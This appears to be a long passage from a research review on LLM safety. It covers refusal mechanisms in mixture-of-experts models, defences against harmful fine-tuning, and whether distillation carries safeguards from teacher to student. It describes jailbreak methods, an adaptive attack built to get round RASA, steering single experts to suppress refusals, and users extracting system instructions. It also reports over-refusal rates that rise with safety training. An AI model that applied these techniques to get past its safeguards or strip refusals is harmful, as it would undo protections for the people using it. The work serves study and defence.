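Kim and colleagues describe the safety of MoE models as "superficial". They argue that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts, which they call safety-critical, and that the model refuses because the router sends the requests there. Attack research supports part of this, since interfering with a few experts can make a model answer many more harmful requests.

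Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, found instead that the router responds mainly to the subject of a request and much less to whether the model refuses. In their first experiment, they gave three MoE models the same harmful request followed by either a ready-made refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the eight experts each continuation used most in each layer. As a control, they compared refusals of two different requests. The table shows how many of the eight experts the two texts in each comparison shared on average.

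| Model | Refusal and compliance, same request | Two refusals, different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request used nearly the same experts, whereas refusals of different requests shared fewer. For Qwen3, the difference in shared experts was small, but the difference in Jensen–Shannon divergence was much larger. This divergence compares all the routing weights and is zero when they are identical. It was 0.01 between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request, and 0.35 between refusals of two different requests.

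The second experiment used harmless requests for code and for translation. Adding an instruction that leads the model to refuse changed the routing very little, with a divergence below 0.04. Switching between code and translation changed it much more, with a divergence of 0.34 when both kinds of request included the instruction and 0.41 when neither did.

In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar subject and wording. For example, a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity became one for instructions on getting a legal identity. The divergence within these pairs averaged 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs of harmful requests or random pairs of harmless ones. Harmful intent therefore had some effect on routing, but less than a change of subject. Some of the 0.10 may also come from differences in subject,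 because some rewrites changed more than the intent. One turned a request about reducing a city to ruins into one about building a beautiful city.

These results suggest that the safety-critical experts may specialise in certain subjects rather than in refusal. Test sets of harmful requests repeatedly cover the same few subjects, such as weapons, hacking and theft. An expert that specialises in one of these subjects would be active on many harmful requests even if it had nothing to do with refusing. It would also be active on harmless questions about that subject.

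The two accounts are compatible because an expert chosen for its subject may still help produce the refusal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out experts linked to particular behaviours. Their first experiment measured routing while the model processed an answer the researchers had supplied. It shows that the model uses much the same experts to write a refusal as to write a compliant answer, but it doesn't show which experts affect whether the model refuses or complies.

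Marbut, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for the experts that affect whether a model refuses. They suppressed refusals in three open MoE models by altering activations, first across a whole layer and then at one expert. Altering the best single expert anywhere in the model had 78% of the whole-layer effect on average, compared with 54% when the expert had to be at the location where whole-layer changes worked best. The signal for refusal also differed from the signal in the routing, which fits the view that the router doesn't itself decide whether to refuse. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the model and has no single mechanism.

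Each expert adds its output to activations that all later layers use, so a large enough change at one expert can influence the whole model. An expert can therefore be a good place to intervene even if refusal doesn't normally originate there, and the 78% doesn't mean that most of a model's refusal behaviour is stored in one expert.

None of these experiments included a dense model, so they can't show that refusal is more concentrated in MoE models. Dense models also rely heavily on small components: in the study of the refusal cliff, switching off 3% of attention heads brought attack success below 10%. To test the fragility claim properly, researchers would need to disable equal shares of a dense model and a matched MoE model and compare how many refusals each lost.

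### How fine-tuning shifts routing

Training an MoE model on maths or summaries can change its routing even if the developer doesn't intend it to. The router's scores depend on the activations it receives, and training changes those activations even if the router's own parameters stay fixed. When two experts have nearly equal scores, as in the four-expert example, a small change can make the router select the other one.

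Kim and colleagues measured this shift on harmful requests with a quantity they call safety routing drift:

drift = KL(p_before ‖ p_after)

Here p_before and p_after are the router's weights for the last token of the request, before and after fine-tuning. The drift is zero if the weights haven't changed.

The researchers fine-tuned three MoE models on 5,500 ordinary instructions and answers. The drift grew during training, and the models gave more harmful answers, even though nothing harmful had been added to the data. Both increased much more when the researchers instead used 5,000 examples of an ordinary task and 500 harmful ones. Drift and harm were strongly correlated across training.

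That correlation is weak evidence that drift causes the harm. Both tend to rise as training continues, possibly for separate reasons. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that dense models, which have no router, also refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data.

Barmina and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of how much fine-tuning damages dense and MoE models. They fine-tuned both versions of Qwen3.5 on the same 7,019 examples of supportive refusals, which covered five subjects, including self-harm and weapons. Both models then refused almost every SorryBench request. But on XSTest, the dense model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 59.0% to 17.0%, and the MoE model's fell from 59.5% to 19.0%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to refuse in the style of the training examples and treated other kinds of request as outside the scope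 of that style.

The dense model lost 42 points and the MoE model lost 40.5. If routing made refusals much easier to damage, the MoE model should have lost more. This is one training run on one unusual dataset, so it doesn't settle the question. However, no other pair of models this closely matched shows that MoE models are more fragile under fine-tuning.

### Keeping the routing in place

Kim and colleagues' remedy, SafeMoE, discourages routing drift during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it records the model's routing weights for 100 harmful requests. At regular intervals, by default once per pass through the data, it pauses fine-tuning and adjusts the model to bring its routing of those requests back towards the recorded weights. The method doesn't need example refusals, because it relies on the original model already routing harmful requests well.

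The table shows the percentage of plain harmful requests that models answered unsafely after being trained to summarise conversations, with 500 harmful examples mixed into the training data. For comparison, the fourth column shows the results of adding safe examples to the data, a method that works on any architecture.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned | With safe examples | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
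| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |

SafeMoE prevented nearly all of the damage and lowered the quality of the summaries by at most one point. The protection was less complete when OLMoE was trained to write database queries instead, with an unsafe rate of 17%, compared with 64% without SafeMoE. When five larger models were trained only on 500 harmful examples, SafeMoE kept the unsafe rate at 8% or lower, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to between 67% and 84%.

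On OLMoE, SafeMoE added 17 seconds, or 2.1%, to a training run of about 13 and a half minutes. Adding safe examples took almost as long, so training time isn't a reason to choose one method over the other.

These results are stronger evidence that routing matters than the correlation is, because changing the drift changed the outcome. But they don't isolate routing as the cause. The router calculates its scores from the model's activations, so keeping the scores stable also keeps some of those activations close to their original values. SafeMoE may work partly because it preserves the model's internal representation of a harmful request, which would also help a dense model.

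The main tests also use deliberately harmful data. A developer who wants to add reasoning to an MoE model would need tests with maths problems or a teacher's reasoning traces, and Kim and colleagues tried neither. They measured safety with plain harmful requests, so their results don't show how well SafeMoE preserves resistance to jailbreaks.

### Repairing experts instead of avoiding them

Keeping a model's old routing can't add safety that the model never had. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to add resistance to jailbreaks. Ordinary safety training that updated all of OLMoE's parameters made the model almost completely resistant to the three jailbreaks they used. But part of the improvement came from sending jailbreak prompts to different experts, and the experts that had produced harmful answers were only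 partly repaired.

They showed this by making the retrained model process each jailbreak prompt with the original model's routing. The share of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%. The original model had given harmless responses to 10–47% of the same prompts, so ordinary training had partly repaired the experts.

Their alternative, RASA, alternates between two steps. The first uses pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plainly and one as a jailbreak. The model must refuse the plain version and answer the jailbreak. For each expert, RASA calculates

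Δ = share of jailbreaks that activate it − share of plain versions that activate it

It then trains the model to refuse by updating only the experts with a high Δ, about 10% to 15% of those in each layer, and leaves the router fixed. In the second step, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak more like the plain request. Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for the selected experts, which are the ones most involved in harmful answers, while Kim and colleagues use it for experts that help the model refuse.

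The model trained with RASA still gave harmless responses to 94–96% of the jailbreak prompts with the original routing restored. The next table compares the original models with SafeMoE and RASA, both trained on all three jailbreaks. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmless responses to each jailbreak, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless XSTest requests.

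| Model | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 47 | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| with SafeMoE | 53 | 18 | 30 | 22 |
| with RASA | 100 | 100 | 98 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| with SafeMoE | 12 | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| with RASA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |

SafeMoE is designed to preserve a model's existing refusals, and these models rarely refused these jailbreaks to begin with. Its poor results here are therefore consistent with its success against harmful fine-tuning.

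RASA's main drawback is over-refusal, which rose from 5% to 24% in the Qwen model. Updating all the parameters was much worse, raising over-refusal to between 50% and 97%. With RASA, scores on maths and general knowledge mostly stayed within four points of the original model's.

RASA works less well against jailbreaks left out of its training. When Liang and colleagues trained models on only one of the three jailbreaks, six of the twelve results on the others were better than the original model's and six were worse. The Qwen model trained on Persuasion gave no harmless responses to FlipAttack. These results don't support the paper's claim of consistent improvement on unseen jailbreaks. A developer therefore needs examples of many kinds of jailbreak, which takes labour to collect.

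The researchers also designed an attack to get round RASA's repairs. It succeeded 12% of the time against the RASA version of OLMoE, compared with 60% after ordinary safety training and 85% against the original. Even an extended version of RASA raised the rate of harmless responses from 20% to only 45–55% against attacks that adapted over a long conversation.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether they had chosen the right experts. Restoring those experts' original parameters reduced harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts reduced them only to 92%. The comparison is less informative because RASA had changed only the experts it selected, so most of the random ones already had their original parameters. The result shows where training put the new refusals, which may differ from where the model's earlier refusals were located.

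The experts RASA selected in OLMoE were mostly in the first four of its 16 layers. Kim and colleagues found the most routing drift in the upper layers of OLMoE, and protecting the upper half of the model worked about as well as protecting all of it. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. But Liang and colleagues found that the average Δ was similar in all layers and that the early ones stood out because their routing varied more from batch to batch. The concentration in the early layers may therefore reflect how RASA selects experts more than where the model handles harmful requests.

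There is little evidence that either remedy works at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 141 billion parameters, and Liang and colleagues tested models with up to 47 billion. Another useful test would be to fine-tune a RASA model and an ordinarily trained one on the same harmless data. If routing is a weak point, the ordinarily trained model should lose more of its safety, because its safety depends more on where the router sends each prompt.

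## What a student model takes from its teacher

DeepSeek trained R1's students on the output of its own models. A developer can also distil a competitor's model by buying access, sending it many prompts and training on the answers. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on a huge scale. They also claimed that the copies lack the originals' safeguards. Evidence of copying doesn't prove the second claim, which depends on what a student learns from its teacher's answers.

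### The claim that copying strips safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argues that models distilled in this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards it built to stop people using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks.

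Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in an April memorandum to government agencies that distillation campaigns allow foreign developers to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. He also conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reports.

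The two claims need different evidence. Anthropic mainly claims that a copy fails to acquire something. A safety test of the copied models could support this, but Anthropic reports no such test. Kratsios's claim is about intent, so supporting it would require showing that a developer removed refusals on purpose, for example by finding and deleting them in the collected answers.

### What the US agencies allege

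The accusations became more detailed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies develop models.

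The agencies allege that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on answers from American models, and that its published training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data. They accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and Alibaba of distilling several Claude models and GPT-5 to make its own models better at programming and customer service.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. R1 came out in January of that year, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original version. DeepSeek may still have copied American models on a large scale, but the advisory is a poor guide to what went into the versions of V3 and R1 that researchers have compared for safety.

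China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day as baseless. It called distillation a neutral method used worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

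The agencies' entries on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba list the skills the companies allegedly copied, such as writing, maths and software engineering, but include no measure of how the resulting models respond to harmful requests. Even if true, the allegations wouldn't show whether the models are safe, because a company could copy these skills and then give its models thorough safety training, or copy nothing and still release an unsafe model.

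### Why a copy might lack refusals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) directly trains the student's responses only to the prompts in its data. A teacher may refuse every request for help with a weapon, but if the developer only asks it about maths and code, the data will contain none of those refusals for the student to copy.

The campaigns Anthropic describes would produce this kind of data. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and targeted coding and tool use. Moonshot, with over 3.4 million, also targeted data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, under 1% of the total. In many of its prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it, which yields reasoning traces even when the teacher's developer hides the real ones. A filter for correct solutions, like the one DeepSeek used when it made the data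 for R1's students, would probably remove any refusals.

Some safeguards can't pass to a student because they aren't part of the model. For example, a company may run separate filters on its service or close the accounts of people who misuse it. When a filter blocks an answer, a student could at most learn to imitate the message that replaces it.

On this account, distillation omits safeguards rather than removing them. A base model trained on code written by Claude never had Claude's refusals, so it can't have lost them. "Strip" better describes what happened to Llama 3.3, which already refused many harmful requests and refused fewer after DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into it. But Meta had taught Llama the refusals it lost, so this loss also differs from the one Kratsios describes.

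A developer can also use a teacher to give a student restrictions that the teacher doesn't have. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. If some of those criteria concerned safety, the student could have learned something about refusing from Claude's grades without being trained on any of Claude's refusals.

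To test the omission account, researchers could train several copies of one base model:

- on a teacher's answers to maths and coding prompts
- on human answers to the same prompts
- on the teacher's maths and coding answers plus its refusals of a few thousand harmful requests

If the missing refusals in the training data are the whole explanation, both copies trained only on maths and code will refuse about as rarely as the base model, whoever wrote the answers, and the copy that also received refusals will behave much more like the teacher. Repeating the experiment with an instruct model would show how much the same data weakens an existing tendency to refuse. Comparing Kimi K3 with Claude would not be enough, because Moonshot may have added its own safety training.

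No published experiment seems to include all of these versions. Three lines of research cover parts of such an experiment, and the first suggests that adding a teacher's refusals to the data is less reliable than the omission account implies.

### Distilling refusals in ten languages

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training student models only on a teacher's responses to harmful prompts. The researchers sent 28,190 such prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three instruct models on its replies. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a different set of 3,150 harmful prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

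| Student | Before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma's rise of 16.6 points comes from a single run, but the effect appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, and the unsafe rate averaged 19.7%. Qwen's smaller rise also recurred, with an average unsafe rate of 8.6%. Llama's rise of 1.4 points is well within the range expected by chance. Llama did give fewer safe answers after training, but mostly because more of its replies were irrelevant or made no sense.

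Qwen's rise in unsafe answers may partly reflect improvement in languages it could barely write before training. Most of the rise came from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were unusable. That share fell by about 10% with training, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. A model that can't write Swahili can't give harmful instructions in it, so the training may have exposed a weakness that was already there.

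Neither the students' small size nor the training method explains the result. The researchers had trained only a small set of added parameters, but Gemma's unsafe rate still reached 19.8% when they updated all of its parameters instead. The rate also rose in larger students, by 8.4 percentage points in a 13B Llama 2 model and 6.8 in a 12B Gemma 3 model, though by less than one point in Qwen3-14B.

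The researchers attribute much of the problem to borderline refusals, which are safe but engage with the subject. Another language model classified only 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline. A borderline reply may explain a controversial piece of history, discuss the options in a multiple-choice question about unsafe behaviour, or steer a risky role-play in a harmless direction. o1-mini could adjust how far it engaged with each request. A student trained only on the finished replies gets many examples of engaging with a dangerous-looking prompt, but little that shows where the teacher would have stopped.

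Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start and more than halved the damage to Gemma's safety. Some of this improvement could have come from training on fewer examples, about 16,000 instead of 28,000, and the researchers did not test this by removing an equal number of replies at random. But changing the length of training had not prevented the rise in unsafe answers, so the kind of reply probably matters more than the number. The safer students may also be less useful, since training on thousands of flat refusals could have made them refuse harmless prompts, which MultiJail does not include.

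The study has no students trained on refusals from another source, such as people or the students themselves, so it can't show how much of the damage came from learning from a teacher and how much from intensive fine-tuning on harmful prompts. Fifty safety examples did prevent most of the loss of safety in s1.1, but those examples included reasoning about why to refuse and were mixed with ordinary problems, whereas the multilingual data consisted only of final replies.

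### Distilling DeepSeek for finance

In July 2026, CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B using finance problems unrelated to political censorship. It then tested whether the student had picked up the teacher's censorship. Censorship is a reasonable stand-in for a safeguard against harm because both are trained habits of refusing or evading certain questions.

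Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, describes the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair, for example, covers the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Pairing the prompts separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss atrocities in general. Four judge models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948).

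DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions in the main political pairs differed by about 45 points. Each student's gap stayed within a point of its starting model's gap. Semafor reports that when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the student described the evidence that they existed.

The omission account predicts this result, because the training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China. Several readers of Gorlla's post objected that the result was therefore obvious. One of them quoted CTGT's write-up, which mentions only 220 training prompts. Gorlla replied that the lack of political content was deliberate, since CTGT wanted to know whether censorship could pass through unrelated text. The design is right for that purpose, though so little training is a weak test of a subtle effect.

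R1's smallest student probably learned from DeepSeek's samples to refuse risky questions in Chinese, so the experiment doesn't rule out a student learning censorship. The results seem to differ because DeepSeek's data included such refusals and CTGT's did not.

CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it sells distilled models to companies in finance and other regulated industries. The models it sells don't use Chinese teachers, but Gorlla told Semafor that companies in these industries hesitate to use anything based on Chinese models, partly because they fear inherited censorship. A reassuring finding could help create a market for such models. CTGT has published its prompts, scoring instructions and code, so other researchers can check the result.

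The experiment covers one pairing of teacher and student, and CTGT did not test harmful requests, so its results do not show whether the finance training weakened the refusals that OpenAI had taught GPT-OSS. The student was an American model that had never had DeepSeek's censorship, just as a Chinese base model trained on Claude's code has never had Claude's refusals. CTGT therefore removed no censorship, and its experiment does not support the Semafor reporter's conclusion that if censorship is easy to strip away, other guardrails are too.

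### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out any reference to it. Misalignment, a general tendency to behave badly, also passed to the student this way. The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, and it may not occur between models with different origins.

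A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ be the parameters that both models start from, and θ + δ the teacher's parameters after the small change that gave it the trait. On any given prompt, the outputs of the two models then differ by approximately Jδ, where J records how much each output changes when each parameter does. Suppose that training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's. One small step changes the student's parameters by

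Δ = η · JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student in the same direction as the teacher's change, take the dot product of the two:

δ · Δ = η · ‖Jδ‖²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the prompt is about. If the student had started from different parameters than the teacher, the difference in outputs would mostly reflect the models' other differences, and there would be no particular reason to expect the step to line up with δ.

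The calculation covers one training step and a small change, and a student that moves part of the way towards its teacher may not show the trait. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the trait a student acquires.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal behavior passes to its student. They weakened the refusals of two instruct models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to five degrees. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned an unweakened copy of the same model on the answers. They fine-tuned a control copy on the unweakened model's answers to the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful JailbreakBench prompts that each teacher and student answered unsafely. It leaves out the slightest degree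 of weakening, which barely changed the teachers.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Konig and colleagues express the result as a transfer ratio:

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

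For the most strongly weakened Qwen teacher, τ is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, so training on harmless questions and answers passed about three fifths of the teacher's loss of safety to the student. The highest τ for Llama was 0.32. Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing, while Qwen students became less safe more steadily. With only 100 prompts, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but a rise from 6% to 60% could not.

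Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but it added only one or two unsafe answers per hundred in the control students. This fits the argument behind ThinkSafe that training a model on its own answers changes it least.

It's harder to tell whether the transfer was subliminal. A teacher that can no longer refuse may also answer harmless questions differently, perhaps with fewer warnings or a more eager opening, and a student could pick up that style. Konig and colleagues argue that their matched prompts leave the teacher's internal state as the only systematic difference, but the altered state can also change the visible text. They could check this by training the Llama student on the weakened Qwen teacher's answers. If the student also became less safe, the cause would be in the text itself and wouldn't depend on the teacher and student sharing an origin. The researchers also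 acknowledge that they need a control that disturbs the teacher's internals in a way unrelated to refusal. This control is important for the strongest Llama teacher, since 19% of its answers had broken down.

Some traits seem to pass between models with different origins. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers fine-tuned the base version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, on answers from several teachers and asked it what it was. It claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of samples after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. Answers from GPT-4o raised the share of samples in which it claimed to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

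OLMo doesn't share starting parameters with Claude, so the calculation above can't explain this. A more likely reason is that OLMo's pretraining text contained writing by Claude alongside Claude's name. Training on similar writing would then make OLMo more likely to produce the name too. If so, a student might also pick up other traits it associates with Claude, possibly including a habit of refusing. Researchers could test this easily by giving the same OLMo models a set of harmful requests.

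### When a student inherits its teacher's behaviour

These results seem to conflict. A teacher's refusals made students less safe, a teacher's censorship did not transfer to its student, and a teacher's lack of refusals transferred through harmless text. The experiments differ in two obvious ways.

| Experiment | Same starting model? | Behaviour present in the data? | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
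| Multilingual refusals | No | Yes | Less safe in two of three students |
| The same, simple refusals only | No | Yes | Safer in two of three students |
| CTGT's censorship test | No | No | No measurable change |
| Konig's weakened teachers | Yes | No | Up to 61% of the teacher's loss |

When the teacher and student have different origins, the training data matter most. CTGT's student didn't acquire a behaviour that was absent from its data. The multilingual students had thousands of examples of the teacher's behaviour but learned it badly, because the judgement behind a reply isn't visible in the final text. Plain refusals involve less judgement, and two of the three students learned them well enough to become safer.

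The form of distillation may matter too, but the evidence is thin. The traditional method trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, which give it more information than the text alone. The multilingual study cites an anonymous 2025 paper, then under review, which found that this method damaged safety about 50% more than training on text. Outsiders usually can't use it on a commercial model, because services such as o1-mini's don't reveal the probabilities. CTGT used a narrower method, which Gorlla describes as giving the model a hint at the point where its reasoning goes wrong and then training it on about the next 100 tokens. That gives the model little chance to pick up a teacher's other habits. None of the three experiments varied the form of distillation while keeping the teacher and the data fixed.

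Two models share an origin if they started from the same parameters, not merely if they come from the same company or country. CTGT plans to distil a Chinese teacher into a Chinese base model such as Qwen, but DeepSeek and Alibaba trained their models separately, so this would not test the condition that seems to matter for subliminal learning. Even a large and a small model from one family have different parameters. Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain the losses in s1.1, which was built by training an Alibaba model on traces from R1.

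R1 is a better candidate, because it and the checkpoint that generated its reasoning samples both started from V3-Base. If the first round of reinforcement learning had made the checkpoint more likely to comply with any request, some of that tendency could have passed to R1 even through traces that were only about maths. Filtering the traces for harmful content would not have caught it. DeepSeek would have to publish safety tests of its intermediate checkpoints to show whether this happened.

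The copying that Anthropic and the US agencies describe is much closer to CTGT's experiment, because the teacher and student come from different companies and the prompts mostly concern coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic is therefore probably right that the copied answers alone don't carry Claude's safeguards into the student. Whether the finished model is unsafe depends on what its developer does next. None of these experiments supports Kratsios's claim that developers strip safeguards deliberately, since a copy made for coding would lack them even if nobody had tried to remove them.

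## Later models that use the same techniques

According to SecurityWeek, the Cisco researchers whose jailbreaks all succeeded against R1 suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Their own results gave some reason to doubt this. The same automatic jailbreaking program succeeded only 26% of the time against o1, which OpenAI had also trained to reason by reinforcement learning. It succeeded 96% of the time against one of the other models, almost as often as against R1.

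Later models provide a better test of whether a technique always weakens refusal, because a single model that uses it and refuses harmful requests well is enough to disprove the claim. Such a model doesn't prove that the technique is harmless, since thorough safety training may have made up for some damage. A difference in refusal between two companies' models is weaker evidence about causes, because the companies differ in many ways besides these techniques.

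### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as mixtures of experts. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, or about 4%, a slightly smaller share than in DeepSeek-V3. Its router picks 4 of 128 experts in each layer. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters.

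OpenAI used reinforcement learning methods similar to those it used for o3 to teach both gpt-oss models to reason, training them on problems in programming, maths, science and other subjects. Many such problems have answers that a program can check, so this training was probably at least partly RLVR. The model card doesn't mention distillation, so the models can be used to test two of the three techniques.

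OpenAI has far more computing power than DeepSeek, but it did not use much more to train gpt-oss-120b. Training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 2.788 million hours for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the same chip with slower connections.

The safety training was more extensive than anything DeepSeek describes for the models distilled from R1. OpenAI first removed harmful material from the pretraining text, especially on biological weapons, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. After pretraining, it used deliberative alignment. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* explains, the model first learns by SFT to recall safety policies and reason about them in its trace. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account.

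OpenAI also trained the gpt-oss models to follow an instruction hierarchy. A company that builds a product on one of these models can give it standing instructions, which a user may try to override. OpenAI used examples of such conflicts to train the models to obey the company over the user.

The next table gives failure rates in percent, so lower is better. The first two rows are simple averages over the categories of harm that OpenAI reports.

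| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in realistic conversations | 11.8 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| Unsafe answers under known jailbreaks | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | – |
| User extracts the standing instructions | 16.8 | 11.9 | 0.7 | – |
| User makes the model say a forbidden phrase | 22.0 | 36.1 | 8.3 | – |

In realistic conversations, both open models were at least as safe as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, and they were about as hard to jailbreak. OpenAI designed the conversations to be harder than its older test of plain requests, on which all four models score near the maximum. The weakest category for gpt-oss-120b was help with non-violent crime, where 30.8% of its answers were unsafe.

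The jailbreak result is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI inserted its own harmful prompts into known jailbreaks, and a determined attacker would also try new ones. The last two rows show a weakness that OpenAI says it can't yet explain. Users could override standing instructions far more often than with o4-mini, so a company can't rely as much on those instructions to keep the model safe.

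OpenAI mentions no external filters in its description of these tests, and the downloaded models come without any. Other researchers' results agree with OpenAI's. In the Huawei researchers' survey of 32 open models, the two gpt-oss models were among the three safest. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gpt-oss-20b's refusals formed gradually and were the most consistent of the four models tested.

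The gpt-oss models are good evidence that neither an MoE design nor reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes weak refusal inevitable. It is not known whether either technique made OpenAI's safety training harder. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the models with a dense version, or test one of them before and after its reasoning training.

### A distilled model that refuses more often

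Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B, a dense model, from the larger mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B-A22B and did not train the smaller model with reinforcement learning. On the harmful and borderline prompts in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Qwen3-8B refused more often than the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek also gave R1's students no reinforcement learning, so that omission alone doesn't explain why they refuse less. The difference may come from the teachers. Alibaba's teacher had completed four stages of post-training, including general reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek generated most of its students' training samples with a checkpoint that had never received a safety reward.

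The distillation methods also differed. DeepSeek trained its students only on finished text. Alibaba used both finished text and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and learns from the teacher's predictions for that answer. *Retaining by Doing* found that models forget less when they train on their own current answers, so on-policy distillation may have helped preserve refusals.

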